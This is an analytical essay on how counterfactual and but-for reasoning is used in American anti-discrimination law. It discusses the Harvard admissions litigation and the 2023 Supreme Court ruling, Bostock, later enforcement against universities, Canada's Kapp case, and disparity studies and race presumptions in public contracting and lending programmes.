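The simulation does less than the phrase "as if white" suggests. Like any attribute-flip test, it leaves the rest of the record alone, so Maya would keep her score of 66. The 4.3 percent figure therefore estimates the Black share if Harvard ignored race and took applicants' records as they are, including any effects of injustice. If Harvard had admitted people on grades and test scores alone, the Black share would have been below 1 percent, which Arcidiacono and colleagues take as a sign of how unequal schooling is before college.

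A total-effect test would measure how much of the plus for race made up for lost opportunities. The regressions do not show this, but they do show that Harvard gave a substantial bonus to white applicants from poor families and almost no bonus, beyond the plus for race, to Black applicants from poor families. If Harvard treated a white man with a 5 percent chance of admission as Black, his chance would rise to 70 percent if he was not poor, but only to 32 percent if he was. This pattern is odd for a programme meant to compensate people for material disadvantage, though less odd for one that aims at racial diversity.

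The choice of white applicants as the reference group also needs a reason. If race had the same effect on every Black applicant, the choice would not change the simulated class, because giving everyone the plus and then raising the bar admits the same people as giving it to nobody. But Harvard treated poverty differently in different racial groups, so treating everyone "as if Black" would nearly abolish the bonus for poor applicants. The choice also determines whether a gap between Black and white applicants looks like a preference or a penalty. Kang defends the usual choice by arguing that white people have historically had the most favoured status and that civil rights statutes give everyone the rights "enjoyed by white citizens".

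The simulation also keeps the same applicants and the same weights on everything except race. Arcidiacono and colleagues say it is not a forecast of what a ban would do. Under a ban, some students newly rejected by the most selective colleges would apply elsewhere, so a college like North Carolina might receive stronger Black and Hispanic applicants. Colleges might also change their criteria. After California banned affirmative action, its selective public universities gave less weight to academic results and more to coming from a less affluent family, which undid part of the ban's effect.

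For the same reasons, enrolment since the 2023 ruling is a poor test of the simulated shares. If a college's Black enrolment fell less than the simulation implied, the college might have changed its criteria or recruited different applicants, and the original estimate of the plus could still be right. The simulation also counts offers of admission and leaves out athletes and the children of alumni, while enrolment counts everyone who accepts a place. Shares by race can also change because more or fewer students decline to state their race. A closer check would compare the offers made to similar groups of applicants before and after the ruling, and re-estimate the weight the college gave to factors other than race.

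### Whether the dispute was about evidence

Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's the Point of Parity?*, argues that the central issue in the case was what counts as discrimination, and that neither side's statistics could settle it. SFFA assumed that applicants of different races with the same credentials must have the same chance of admission. Kohler-Hausmann calls this conditional statistical parity and writes its violation as

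P(A = 1 | X = x, G = b) ≠ P(A = 1 | X = x, G = w),

where A = 1 means admission, X stands for the credentials Harvard values, and G is the applicant's racial group. Card largely accepted this definition, as did the judge. To defend Harvard, Card added more credentials to X until the difference between Asian American and white applicants disappeared.

Kohler-Hausmann tests the definition on poverty. In the example, 20,000 people apply for 2,000 places, and only 129 of the 2,000 with the best academic records come from poor families. To admit even one more poor student, the college has to pass over someone with a better record. Poor applicants then have a better chance than others with the same record. Few people would call this unjust, because having fewer resources for learning is part of what it means to be poor. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the same is true of race, since unequal schooling and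 wealth are part of what makes racial groups what they are.

Calling the conflict between parity and diversity a mathematical fact is a slight overstatement. A college could raise its share of poor students by admitting applicants by lottery, which satisfies parity because everyone has the same chance. But the conflict is real if the college wants to keep selecting for academic strength while giving a disadvantaged group more places than its members' academic records would earn.

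Kohler-Hausmann also explains why the judge could not easily have ruled for Asian Americans and still preserved affirmative action. In the top academic tenth, white applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Asian American applicants to get a high personal rating, and Black applicants were 2.1 times as likely. If unequal ratings for people with equal records are discrimination, a court that condemned the first gap would need a reason to apply a different standard to the second.

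Kohler-Hausmann's *What Did SFFA Ban?*, written after the Supreme Court's ruling, makes the same point with taxes. If everyone pays the same number of dollars, people with different incomes pay different shares of their income. Whether this is equal treatment depends on what people with unequal incomes owe, which can't be settled by the meaning of "equal" alone.

People who think the regressions did show discrimination have a good answer when the comparison is between Asian American and white applicants. As Arcidiacono and colleagues point out, affirmative action should affect neither group. Its supporters and opponents can therefore agree that Asian American and white applicants with equal records should have an equal chance of admission. The evidence about the personal rating then matters a great deal, because if a college can defend itself simply by controlling for a subjective rating,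 it can discriminate by lowering that rating for a group it disfavours.

Kohler-Hausmann's argument does not remove this worry. If it is right, we should expect personal ratings to favour groups that academic selection alone would leave underrepresented. That could explain the high ratings of Black and Hispanic applicants, but the pursuit of diversity hardly explains why white applicants had better personal ratings than Asian Americans. White applicants made up 37 percent of the class Harvard chose, and would have made up 36 percent of a class chosen on academic records alone. Kohler-Hausmann says it would be surprising if Harvard were free of stereotypes about Asian Americans.

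Kohler-Hausmann's argument is much stronger when applied to the plus, because both sides agreed that Harvard took race into account and disagreed about whether it should. The estimates still matter to people who think that whether it should depends on the size of the plus. Someone might accept a plus that decides between two nearly equal applicants but object to one that quadruples a group's average chance of admission.

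## Moving from a measured effect to a legal finding

Both experts in the Harvard case accepted that being Black or Hispanic improved an applicant's chances, so the judges had to decide whether that effect was unlawful under two American laws. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination "on the ground of race" in any programme that receives federal money. The Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution prohibits states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and the courts held Harvard, a private university that takes federal money, to the same standard. In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), six Supreme Court justices ruled that the programmes at Harvard and North Carolina violated the Equal Protection Clause. Justice Gorsuch, joined only by Justice Thomas, added that Title VI leads to the same result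 more directly, through the but-for test.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, which comes from accident law, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Most outcomes have more than one such cause. A crash may need both a fast driver and a wet road.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the test to employers who had fired workers for being gay or transgender. The statute prohibits discrimination "because of" sex. As OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v. Clayton County* explains, the Court held that this covers any dismissal that would not have occurred but for the worker's sex, even if it had other causes. Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, imagined a model employee who introduces his or her wife to a manager at an office party. A company that fires anyone it knows to be gay would fire this employee if she were a woman but not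 if he were a man.

The Court called this reading of the statute traditional. Sperino (2023) disputes that in *The Causation Canon*, finding that the rule that causal words in statutes mean but-for causation did not exist until 2013 and was not certain until 2020.

In the Harvard case, Justice Gorsuch read "on the ground of" in Title VI to mean "because of". On this reading, a university breaks the law if it intentionally treats one applicant worse than a "similarly situated" applicant and would not have done so but for race. It cannot defend itself by pointing to other factors in the decision, its good intentions, or the benefit to a racial group as a whole. The trial court had found that at least 10 percent of Harvard's admitted class would probably not have got in without race-conscious admissions, which Gorsuch considered more than enough to meet this test.

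This is close to an attribute-flip test, except that the law also requires intent. The result depends largely on what "similarly situated" means. Discrimination had lowered the score of Maya, the invented applicant, from 74 to 66. She is similarly situated to a white applicant who scored 66 if we compare scores, but to one who scored 74 if we compare merit. In his concurrence, Gorsuch takes the comparison by score for granted. He could answer that an office that gives no plus does not intentionally treat Maya worse because of race. That is a good defence of such an office, but it does not establish that she should be compared with the white applicant who scored 66 when an office does give a plus.

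### What the majority decided

Under the Constitution, a decision affected by race can still be lawful if it survives strict scrutiny, in which the government must show that it has a compelling reason to classify people by race and that doing so is necessary. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court majority, found that the universities' programmes failed for several reasons.

One reason the Court rejected the admissions programs was that nobody could measure their goals. Harvard wanted to train future leaders and produce new knowledge, and Roberts asked how a court could tell when a university had trained enough leaders to stop considering race. He contrasted this with cases in which courts had allowed racial remedies. A court can work out how much back pay would make the victims of a discriminating employer whole. In a school segregation case, it can compare the actual distribution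 of pupils with the one that would have existed if the authorities had obeyed the Constitution.

Like a total-effect test, these counterfactuals concern what would have happened without an injustice. The Court accepts them when the injustice is a specific violation by an identified institution. It has long refused to accept discrimination by society at large as a reason for racial preferences, calling such claims "inherently unmeasurable" in a 1989 contracting case. Even a good estimate that Black applicants had lost 8 points to discrimination would therefore not have saved Harvard's programme. In any case, neither university had defended its programme as a remedy for past discrimination.

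Roberts also objected to the racial categories. The universities counted all Asian applicants together, whether their families came from India or Korea, and North Carolina's lawyer did not know how it classified applicants from the Middle East. A university aiming for more Hispanic students would apparently prefer a class with 15 percent from Mexico to one with 10 percent from several Latin American countries. Gorsuch added that a federal commission had devised the categories in the 1970s for collecting data, and that regulators had warned against using them to decide eligibility for federal programmes. An analyst who changes "Asian" to "white" in Harvard's records relies on the same categories, so the result is an average over groups whom admissions officers may have treated quite differently.

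The best-known part of the opinion concerns the rule that race may never be a "negative" for an applicant. Harvard argued that preferring some applicants did not count against the rest, just as preferring good musicians does not penalize applicants who play no instrument. Roberts replied that admissions are "zero-sum", meaning that one applicant's gain is another's loss. He cited a finding that Harvard's use of race had reduced Asian American admissions by 11.1 percent. Justice Sotomayor's dissent traced this figure to a footnote about the federal government's calculation that the Asian American share would have been 27 percent, rather than 24 percent, without the use of race.

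A plus for race does leave fewer places for other applicants, but so does a plus for anything else, such as playing the cello. The Court therefore needed a further reason to object to the plus for race and not the plus for the cello. It held that judging people by ancestry demeans them, and that a university that values race for its own sake assumes that students of one race think alike.

Finally, the programmes had no end date. In 2003 the Court had said it expected racial preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years, but neither university could say when it would stop. Roberts took the steady make-up of Harvard's classes as a sign of racial balancing, noting that the Black share of those admitted had stayed between 10.0 and 11.7 percent for a decade. Sotomayor answered that the pool of applicants had been steady as well, and that a college admitting on test scores alone would show the same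 pattern. She was right that the steady shares prove little by themselves. But Harvard's committee also compared each class with the previous year's and could give extra attention to a group whose share had dropped, which is evidence that it watched the numbers.

### Essays about race

The ruling lets universities consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected his or her life. A university may reward a student who overcame discrimination, provided that it rewards the student's courage and determination. It may not use essays to bring back the system the Court had just struck down. (The Court also left military academies out of its ruling, because they might have distinct interests.)

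Kohler-Hausmann doubts that an admissions officer can follow the instruction about essays without drawing further conclusions from race. In one example from *What Did SFFA Ban?*, a Black applicant and a white applicant both write that growing up in rural Wisconsin shaped their outlook. About 94 percent of people there are white, so the white applicant grew up mostly among people of the same race and the Black applicant did not. An officer who finds the Black applicant's experience more unusual is inferring something neither applicant wrote. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the majority would allow some such inferences and forbid others, and that it has not explained how to tell them apart.

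### The dissents

The Supreme Court's three dissenting justices argued that the Equal Protection Clause never required colour-blindness. Sotomayor pointed out that the Congress that proposed the clause in 1866 had rejected wording that would have banned all racial distinctions. The same Congress expanded the Freedmen's Bureau, a federal agency that served mainly Black people. Between 1867 and 1870, the Bureau spent about $408,000 on Black colleges and $3,000 on white ones. Opponents complained that this was special treatment, but Congress overrode a presidential veto to continue the Bureau.

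Sotomayor also thought the majority was inconsistent. The Court had allowed border agents to treat "Mexican appearance" as one reason among several for stopping a car, and had accepted interests as vague as public confidence in judges. She argued that if race can count towards suspicion, it should also count towards a place at a university. Roberts replied that earlier rulings had already rejected the dissenters' main argument, that states may use racial measures to remedy the effects of discrimination in society. He also said the dissenters were asking judges to pick winners and losers by skin colour.

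Sotomayor and the majority interpreted the same estimate for North Carolina differently. The university's expert had calculated that race explained 1.2 percent of decisions on in-state applicants and 5.1 percent on out-of-state applicants. Sotomayor called this a very small share. The majority multiplied the percentages by the number of applicants, about 57,000 in-state and 106,000 out-of-state over several years, which gives roughly 6,000 decisions in total. It described race as decisive for hundreds or thousands of people a year. The total will matter to anyone who thinks each of those people was wronged, though the percentage may matter more when judging the programme as a whole.

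### A preference needs a baseline

Kohler-Hausmann's main criticism is that the majority relies on a view of fair treatment that it never states. The argument begins with the word "discrimination", which can mean taking race into account or doing so wrongfully. The majority wrote that eliminating discrimination means "eliminating all of it", yet strict scrutiny permits some uses of race. The Court therefore needs to explain what makes a use of race wrongful, much as criminal law has to define which killings are murders.

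Calling something a preference does not provide that explanation. In-state students at the University of North Carolina pay about $9,000 in tuition, and out-of-state students pay about $39,000. We could call this a discount for residents or a surcharge for everyone else without changing anyone's bill. Which description seems natural depends on which price we consider normal. The majority used the phrase "racial preferences" nine times, and Kohler-Hausmann complains that it never said what the normal way to judge an applicant was.

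Kohler-Hausmann challenges the suggestion that the normal way to assess applicants is to forget about race. In Kohler-Hausmann's example, an admissions officer believes that poor applicants get lower test scores partly because they have fewer tutors and less practice. The university then tells the officer to disregard social class. The officer still has to decide what a poor applicant's score indicates about future work, but can no longer use those beliefs to interpret it. The philosopher Ned Hall raised a similar objection to testing a cause by imagining it cleanly removed from history. Something has to take the cause's place, and Hall asked whether it was supposed to be "The Void".

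The university might mean that the officer should read every score as if a well-off applicant had earned it, or that class has no more to do with test scores than bunions do. Both readings are definite, but the first needs a justification and the second is false if class affects scores. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the same is true of race. The majority sometimes describes race as irrelevant, like bunions, but nobody would subject a rule about bunions to strict scrutiny. If race deserves special protection, it must be because of how it affects people's lives, and the Court then has to say what fair treatment requires given those facts.

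The Court's defenders can answer part of this. They can openly state a baseline, such as that a score of 66 counts as 66 whoever earned it, and defend it by arguing that officials allowed to adjust for race will do it badly or abuse the power. They can also say that race is irrelevant to what a person deserves but still dangerous for officials to use, which is probably what Justice Thomas means by a "legally irrelevant trait". That position is consistent, but it is a view about how race works in society and what institutions should do about it, which Kohler-Hausmann says any reading of the clause needs. Kohler-Hausmann's argument shows that the majority left out a premise, but it doesn't settle whether that premise is true.

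### Whether the but-for test can do without one

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022) make a related criticism of *Bostock* in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*. They start with a driver who hits a child while going 65 miles an hour in a 25 zone. To decide whether the speeding caused the injury, a court imagines the driver going 25. Going 70 would also be a way of not going 65, but the court picks 25 because the driver had a duty not to go faster. In accident law, then, the judge decides what the defendant should have done before applying the but-for test.

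In discrimination cases, the Supreme Court instead imagines changing the plaintiff. The *Bostock* majority compared a gay man with a woman who is also attracted to men, and concluded that the employer would have kept her. Justice Alito, dissenting, compared him with a lesbian, who is also attracted to her own sex, and concluded that the employer would have fired her too. Both apply the but-for test correctly to the comparison they chose. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann think neither the idea of causation nor the statute's wording favours one comparison over the other. They want courts to decide first whether a policy is discriminatory, for instance because it reinforces a group's subordinate position, and then whether it caused the plaintiff's loss.

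In admissions, this method would shift the argument to what duty the university has. If it has a duty to ignore race, the plus it gives Black applicants breaches that duty, and a white applicant who would have got in without the plus has a claim. If it has a duty to make up for discrimination, a Black applicant could complain that the plus was too small. This is clearer than arguing about counterparts. But judges would have to decide openly which duty applies, the question on which the country is most divided, and some people will prefer a test that at least looks factual.

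Koppelman (2021), in *Koppelman vs. Berman and Krishnamurthi*, disputes that *Bostock* was arbitrary. The paper defends the decision's causal reasoning against two scholars who say that the employers were motivated by sexual orientation and not by sex. Koppelman replies that they are misled because sexual orientation happens to have its own word.

Eyer (2021) gives the fullest defence of the test in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*. Eyer is concerned with ordinary plaintiffs, most of whom lose. Of litigated outcomes, 86 percent are dismissals before trial, often under technical rules that have little to do with whether the employer treated the person differently. Eyer would have judges and juries consider all the evidence and decide whether the outcome would have been different had the person been white, or a man. A plaintiff would not need to identify a particular bigot or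 prove a conscious motive. Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Causation Standard You're Looking for*, welcomes the result in *Bostock* but rejects this standard as the way forward.

Eyer admits that affirmative action is in "obvious tension" with the but-for principle, but thinks that supporters of affirmative action have little left to lose by adopting the principle. Courts already treated racial preferences as unequal treatment, and most employers who defended traditional affirmative action plans in court lost. Two years later, the Harvard ruling confirmed that courts saw racial preferences this way.

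Eyer also argues that the test could protect other remedial programmes. A government has a racial purpose if it sets up a health service open to everyone in order to reduce high death rates among Black mothers. But it would probably have done the same if white mothers had been dying at those rates, so race is not a but-for cause of the programme.

This comparison changes the race of a whole group but keeps its disadvantage. If it were allowed in admissions, Harvard could say that it would have given white applicants a plus had they been the underrepresented group, and the plus would pass. Eyer avoids this by applying the argument only to programmes that do not sort individuals by race. That line is reasonable, and the Court draws a similar one, but it comes from a view about what is wrong with racial classification, not from the but-for test, which could be applied equally well to programmes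 on either side.

### Race-neutral means

The largest question the 2023 ruling left open is whether a university may pursue racial diversity by means that never mention an applicant's race. During the case, SFFA itself proposed that Harvard drop its preferences for the children of donors, alumni and staff and give more weight to economic disadvantage. Its lawyer suggested measuring wealth instead of income because that would increase the number of Black students admitted. SFFA and some of the justices also approved of plans that admit the top 10 percent of each high school.

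Yet when Roberts asked about adopting such measures to reach a certain level of minority students, SFFA's lawyer said that a policy adopted solely for racial diversity would probably be unlawful. Kohler-Hausmann points out that, on this view, a university that followed SFFA's suggestions for the reason SFFA gave would be breaking the law. It could legally make the same changes only for some other reason, even if it knew how they would affect the racial mix.

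That distinction is hard to apply because people can have racial and other aims at the same time. Justice Kavanaugh asked whether a plus for descendants of slaves would be race-neutral, and SFFA's lawyer called it a very difficult question. In 2009 the Court ruled that the city of New Haven violated employment law by discarding a promotion exam after no Black firefighter scored high enough for promotion. It treated the city's decision as one made because of race, and did not decide the constitutional question. In February 2024 it declined to hear *Coalition for TJ*, a challenge to a selective Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, but Kohler-Hausmann reads the case as a sign that some justices are willing to restrict such policies.

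Older sources support the other side. Justice Kennedy wrote in 2007 that school boards could choose sites for new schools and draw attendance zones with race in mind. He thought such measures were unlikely to need strict scrutiny because they do not treat any pupil differently by race. Eyer reported in 2021 that most courts had been reluctant to treat policies like these as intentional discrimination.

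An attribute-flip test cannot resolve this dispute. If a college gives the same credit to every applicant from a poor family, changing the race on an applicant's file doesn't change the decision, so the college passes the test whatever its reasons for the policy. An investigator who thinks the purpose makes the policy unlawful has to look for evidence of that purpose in emails, minutes and the alternatives the college rejected.

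### Enforcement against universities

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann predicted that disputes about whether institutions were obeying the ruling would draw in experts in causal inference and determine what the ruling prohibits. By 2026 the federal government was making its own findings. On 6 August the Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of unlawfully considering race, according to Fortune's *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants over white* (2026). It had recently made similar findings against the medical schools of Yale and the University of California, Los Angeles, and in June it announced investigations of 15 more. The administration had also demanded that selective colleges collect admissions data to show they were complying.

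As Fortune reports them, the findings against Duke rest on three kinds of evidence:

- Black and Hispanic applicants were much more likely to get in than white and Asian applicants with the same academic credentials.
- In 2024 and 2025, the median entrance exam score of rejected white and Asian applicants was higher than that of admitted Black applicants.
- The school used personal essays, and whether an applicant was the first in the family to go to college, as stand-ins for race.

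Duke replied that it was reviewing the letter and was committed to following the law in a way consistent with its academic mission. The department was seeking a settlement, so the conclusions were its own and not a court's.

The comparison of medians is the weakest of the three. A school that admitted people by lottery, ignoring both race and scores, would show the same pattern whenever white and Asian applicants had higher scores on average. Duke does not admit by lottery, and at a school that relies heavily on the exam, the pattern suggests that something else was helping Black applicants, but it cannot show what.

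The comparison at equal credentials is better evidence, but like the regressions in the Harvard case, it depends on what the analyst leaves out. The omission matters more here because the Court allows a school to reward applicants for courage in the face of racial discrimination, and Black applicants probably have more occasion to write about that. A school that followed the ruling could therefore admit Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same grades and scores. A gap in admission rates could mean that a school is following the ruling or evading it, though a very large gap would be hard to explain by essays alone. Even complete data on grades, scores and race would not resolve this uncertainty.

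An investigator would learn more from how the readers scored the essays than from changing the race on the file, which would help little because essays about race are hard to change to match. If white applicants who had overcome comparable hardship got less credit, or if the readers' instructions mentioned racial targets, that would be strong evidence of a hidden preference.

The complaint about first-generation students depends on the unsettled law. If Duke credited all such applicants equally, the department has to argue that Duke chose the criterion for its racial effect. Fortune quotes Harmeet Dhillon, the department's head of civil rights, as saying that using diversity essays to identify preferred races "is still illegal discrimination based on race". Few lawyers would disagree, but the published comparisons do not settle the factual question of whether Duke used essays that way.

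### A constitution that permits ameliorative programmes

Canada's constitution explicitly allows affirmative action. Section 15 of its Charter of Rights guarantees equality without discrimination, but adds that this does not rule out programmes meant to improve the conditions of disadvantaged groups, including those disadvantaged because of race.

The leading case is *R v Kapp* (2008). The government had given three Aboriginal communities the exclusive right to fish for salmon at the mouth of the Fraser River for 24 hours. Mostly non-Aboriginal commercial fishers fished in protest, and when they were charged, they argued that the licence discriminated against them by race. On a but-for test they had a strong argument, because they could have fished legally had they belonged to one of the communities. The Supreme Court of Canada nevertheless upheld the programme. It held that a government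 does not discriminate when it distinguishes between people on a ground such as race if the programme has a genuine ameliorative purpose and targets a disadvantaged group identified by that ground.

Canadian judges therefore start from the constitution's baseline, which treats helping a disadvantaged group as part of equality rather than an exception that needs justifying. They still need evidence that the group is disadvantaged and that the programme could plausibly help. But they do not need to know how much discrimination harmed each person, which makes the rule easy to apply but less protective of people a programme excludes. If a government programme gave people in Maya's position 10 points to make up for a loss of 8, a Canadian court would probably uphold it.

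## Proving past discrimination in contracting and lending

When a city gives minority-owned firms an advantage in bidding for its contracts, it is often easy to show that race changed who won. To defend the programme, the city must answer the harder counterfactual question of how much work those firms would have won if nobody had discriminated against them. Harvard never offered this kind of defence, but cities and federal agencies have relied on it for more than thirty years.

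### The rule from Richmond

The rule comes from *Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.*, a 1989 U.S. Supreme Court case. Richmond, Virginia, required the main contractors on its building projects to pass at least 30 percent of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. The city pointed out that half its residents were Black, while minority firms had received less than 1 percent of its main construction contracts. The Court struck down the plan, holding that a city may use race as a remedy only with strong evidence that the city itself discriminated or that its money supported discrimination by the local construction industry.

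The Court rejected the comparison with Richmond's population because most residents are not building contractors. It wanted to know what share of qualified firms were minority-owned and what share of the city's construction money went to those firms, but Richmond knew neither figure. Justice O'Connor wrote, in a passage reprinted by Open Casebook, that a large gap between the number of qualified minority firms willing to do the work and the number actually hired could support an inference of exclusion.

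Cities therefore began to commission disparity studies, which calculate

disparity ratio = minority firms' share of spending / minority firms' share of available firms.

A ratio of 1 means that minority firms won as much as would be expected from their numbers. Consultants commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of substantial underuse. The denominator is the counterfactual, meaning what minority firms would win without discrimination. The result therefore depends on which firms the analyst counts as available.

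### Whether to control for firm size

Suppose a city has 1,000 construction firms, 200 of them minority-owned. The city spends $100 million on construction, and minority-owned firms win $8 million of it. Only 500 of the firms are large enough for the city's projects, and 50 of those are minority-owned.

| Firms counted as available | Minority share of firms | Expected spending | Actual spending | Ratio |
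|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20% | $20 million | $8 million | 0.4 |
| The 500 large enough | 10% | $10 million | $8 million | 0.8 |

The first row suggests severe discrimination and the second suggests little or none, although the spending is the same in both.

Which row is right depends on why so few minority firms are large. In the example, 25 percent of minority firms are large enough for the work, compared with 56 percent of other firms. If minority firms had grown as often as other firms, about 112 would be large, and they would make up 20 percent of the large firms too. Firms grow by borrowing, winning earlier contracts and obtaining surety bonds, in which an insurer promises to pay if the contractor doesn't finish a job. If banks, insurers and main contractors discriminated, they kept some minority firms small. An analyst who counts only large firms then treats the results of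 that discrimination as a neutral starting point, much as an admissions office does when it takes Maya's score of 66 at face value.

Counting every firm has the opposite fault of assuming that discrimination explains the whole difference in size. Some firms are small because they are new or because their owners prefer them that way. A firm with three employees also cannot build a bridge, even if discrimination kept it small. Suppose the city found that discrimination had kept 30 minority firms below the necessary size. Without that discrimination, 80 of 530 large firms would be minority-owned, or 15 percent, and the ratio would be 0.53. The city would need evidence about loans, bonds and the growth of firms to get that figure, and its own contract records do not contain that evidence.

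Courts also have a legal reason to ask for the control. If minority firms are smaller because their owners inherited less wealth or went to worse schools, then under *Croson* the cause counts as discrimination by society at large, which a city may not use race to remedy. The control removes these effects from the ratio, but it also removes the effects of discrimination within the local construction industry, which a city may use race to remedy.

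Firm size was decisive in *Engineering Contractors Association of South Florida v. Metropolitan Dade County*, a 1997 case from Florida. The county's statistics showed that firms owned by minorities and women received too little construction work, but most of the significant gaps disappeared when the analysis controlled for firm size. A federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's finding that the evidence was too weak, and the county lost its programmes.

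In 2003 a different appeals court upheld Denver's programme in *Concrete Works of Colorado v. City and County of Denver*. It accepted that minority firms could be smaller and less experienced because of discrimination in the industry. This reasoning handles the causal problem better. The city also had evidence of discrimination by lenders and contractors, so the court did not have to guess why the firms were small.

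The federal government now sides with those who want the control. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Disadvantaged Business Enterprise Program and Disadvantaged Business Enterprise in Airport Concessions Program* (2025) requires a "detailed capacity analysis" in any disparity study that a state uses to set its contracting goals. The department expects this requirement to go beyond standard practice in many places, but it does not tell analysts what to do if discrimination has reduced a firm's capacity.

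### Houston's study

A better ratio may no longer be enough. In *Landscape Consultants of Texas, Inc. v. City of Houston* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas struck down the racial parts of two contracting programmes, one run by the city and one by Midtown, a local management district.

Midtown had awarded minority-owned bidders up to ten extra points out of 100. In 2022 Metropolitan, a landscaping company that did not qualify, lost a $350,000 contract to a firm that did. Both sides agreed that Metropolitan would have won with the ten points, so an attribute-flip test would have added no information. About 95 percent of the workers at Metropolitan and its sister company belonged to racial minorities, but only the owner's race counted. Houston used subcontracting goals instead, and in 2025 it raised the goal for the two companies' line of work from 11 to 19 percent.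 The two companies would have to subcontract that whole share to minority-owned firms, while a minority-owned competitor could do half of it with its own staff.

Houston defended its programme with a 2024 disparity study. The city's expert testified that minority firms were significantly underused and that Houston was passively taking part in discrimination, but conceded that the study had not identified any discriminatory act by the city. That concession decided the issue against Houston because the court read the 2023 admissions ruling, together with the Supreme Court's April 2026 decision on racial gerrymandering in *Louisiana v. Callais*, to require specific past violations of the Constitution or a statute. Midtown had no disparity study of its own area and conceded that it had no evidence of discrimination in its contracting.

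This is stricter than O'Connor's passage about inferring exclusion from statistics. If higher courts adopt the Houston reading, the argument over firm size will matter much less, because even a perfect ratio would not show who discriminated against whom. Supporters of such programmes can fairly object that contractors who exclude minority firms seldom write down their reasons, so a statistical pattern may be the only evidence. Opponents can answer that the programmes burden companies like Metropolitan, which may never have discriminated against anyone, and that a city should have to prove more before imposing that burden.

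The Houston case was also a weak test of the stricter rule, because the city's study had not looked for specific violations. The city and Midtown were considering an appeal in August, according to Bradley (2026), a law firm. Missouri is suing Kansas City over a similar programme. Curran and Bell (2026), two construction lawyers, list New York, Illinois, Georgia and Massachusetts among the states that still have special provisions for firms owned by minorities and women.

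### Presuming disadvantage from race

The federal programme for disadvantaged transport contractors avoided some of this work by presuming disadvantage based on race and sex. It aimed to direct 10 percent of federal highway construction money to small firms with "socially and economically disadvantaged" owners. White men had to prove that they were disadvantaged, while women and members of the listed racial groups normally did not.

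Officials therefore had to decide who belonged to each group. Ralph Taylor, who owned an insurance business in Washington State, had grown up thinking of himself as white. In 2010 a DNA test estimated his ancestry as 90 percent European, 6 percent Indigenous American and 4 percent sub-Saharan African. He applied for minority status. The state office eventually certified his firm under its own programme but refused to certify it under the federal one. Taylor sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal.

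The wording of the federal rules gave Taylor some support. They defined Black Americans as people with "origins in any of the Black racial groups of Africa" and set no minimum amount of ancestry. But officials who doubted a claim could also ask whether the applicant had long identified as a member of the group and whether the relevant community agreed. Those questions suit a programme about social disadvantage much better, because a bank or client could hardly have turned Taylor away over ancestry that neither he nor they knew about.

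Kahn (2021), in *The Legal Weaponization of Racialized DNA*, contrasts this case with an opposite use of genetics. A conservative appeals judge in Texas argued that, because race is not genetic, racial categories are arbitrary and cannot support affirmative action. That does not follow, since people can suffer losses for belonging to a group that has no biological basis. Taylor's case does show a practical difficulty, though. Once officials stop relying on ancestry, they have to judge how other people see an applicant, and few people want a government office to do that.

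Two contractors in Kentucky challenged the presumption in *Mid-America Milling*. In September 2024 the judge found it probably unconstitutional, partly because the government had no evidence that the Department of Transportation had discriminated against each of the groups the presumption favoured. The department has since dropped the presumption. Every owner must now submit a personal narrative about specific hardships and lost opportunities, and states may not set contract goals until they have reassessed all the firms they had certified. The department estimated the one-time cost of writing the narratives at $91.9 million.

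The new rule has its own counterfactual problem. Owners must show that they are worse off than "similarly situated" people who are not disadvantaged. If a firm stayed small after a bank refused it a loan, its owner could be compared with owners of other small firms, or with owners of firms as large as it might have become with the loan. The rule also forbids any finding of disadvantage that rests even partly on race, so it is unclear how an owner could use the fact that the bank refused the loan because of race.

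No court has finally decided whether the old presumption was lawful. By 2025 the government agreed with the contractors who had sued in *Mid-America Milling Company v. United States Department of Transportation*, and both sides asked the court to declare the presumption unconstitutional. Minority- and women-owned firms that had joined the case objected. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky dismissed the case because the department had already given the contractors what they wanted, and the court lifted its earlier injunction. Congress has not repealed the statute that requires the presumption, so a later administration could try to restore it.

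The Small Business Administration has gone further with its 8(a) programme, which helps disadvantaged small firms win federal contracts. The programme used a similar racial presumption until a Tennessee court stopped it in 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SBA Finalizes Rule Broadly Changing Social Disadvantage Requirements in 8(a) Program* (2026) describes the replacement, which took effect on 10 September. Any citizen can now qualify as socially disadvantaged by showing that an institution discriminated against their racial, ethnic or cultural group, or favoured another group, and that this caused the applicant material economic harm. Unlawful affirmative action counts as discrimination. Applicants must still prove economic disadvantage separately.

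An owner who lost a contract the way Metropolitan did could therefore use that loss to enter a programme that Congress created for disadvantaged firms. A Black owner can use the same test, but an owner harmed by affirmative action may find it easier to pass. The rule accepts evidence such as public policies, company documents and court rulings. An institution that prefers minority firms usually has a written policy, while a contractor who quietly avoids them does not.

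### Credit programmes

Lending law used to require less proof than *Croson* does. A for-profit lender could set up a special purpose credit programme for Black business owners if it had a written plan and evidence that, under its usual standards, such borrowers would probably get no loan or get one on worse terms. It did not have to prove that race was the cause, and a disadvantage that came from lower incomes or shorter credit histories could be enough.

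Under the 2026 ban, even proof that race caused earlier refusals would not let lenders use race in for-profit programmes. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the ban also covers colour, national origin and sex. Lenders may still use some other protected traits, such as religion and age, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires something close to a but-for test for those. Its 2025 proposal, which Husch Blackwell says the bureau adopted without changes, required evidence that each borrower would have gone without the credit because of that trait.

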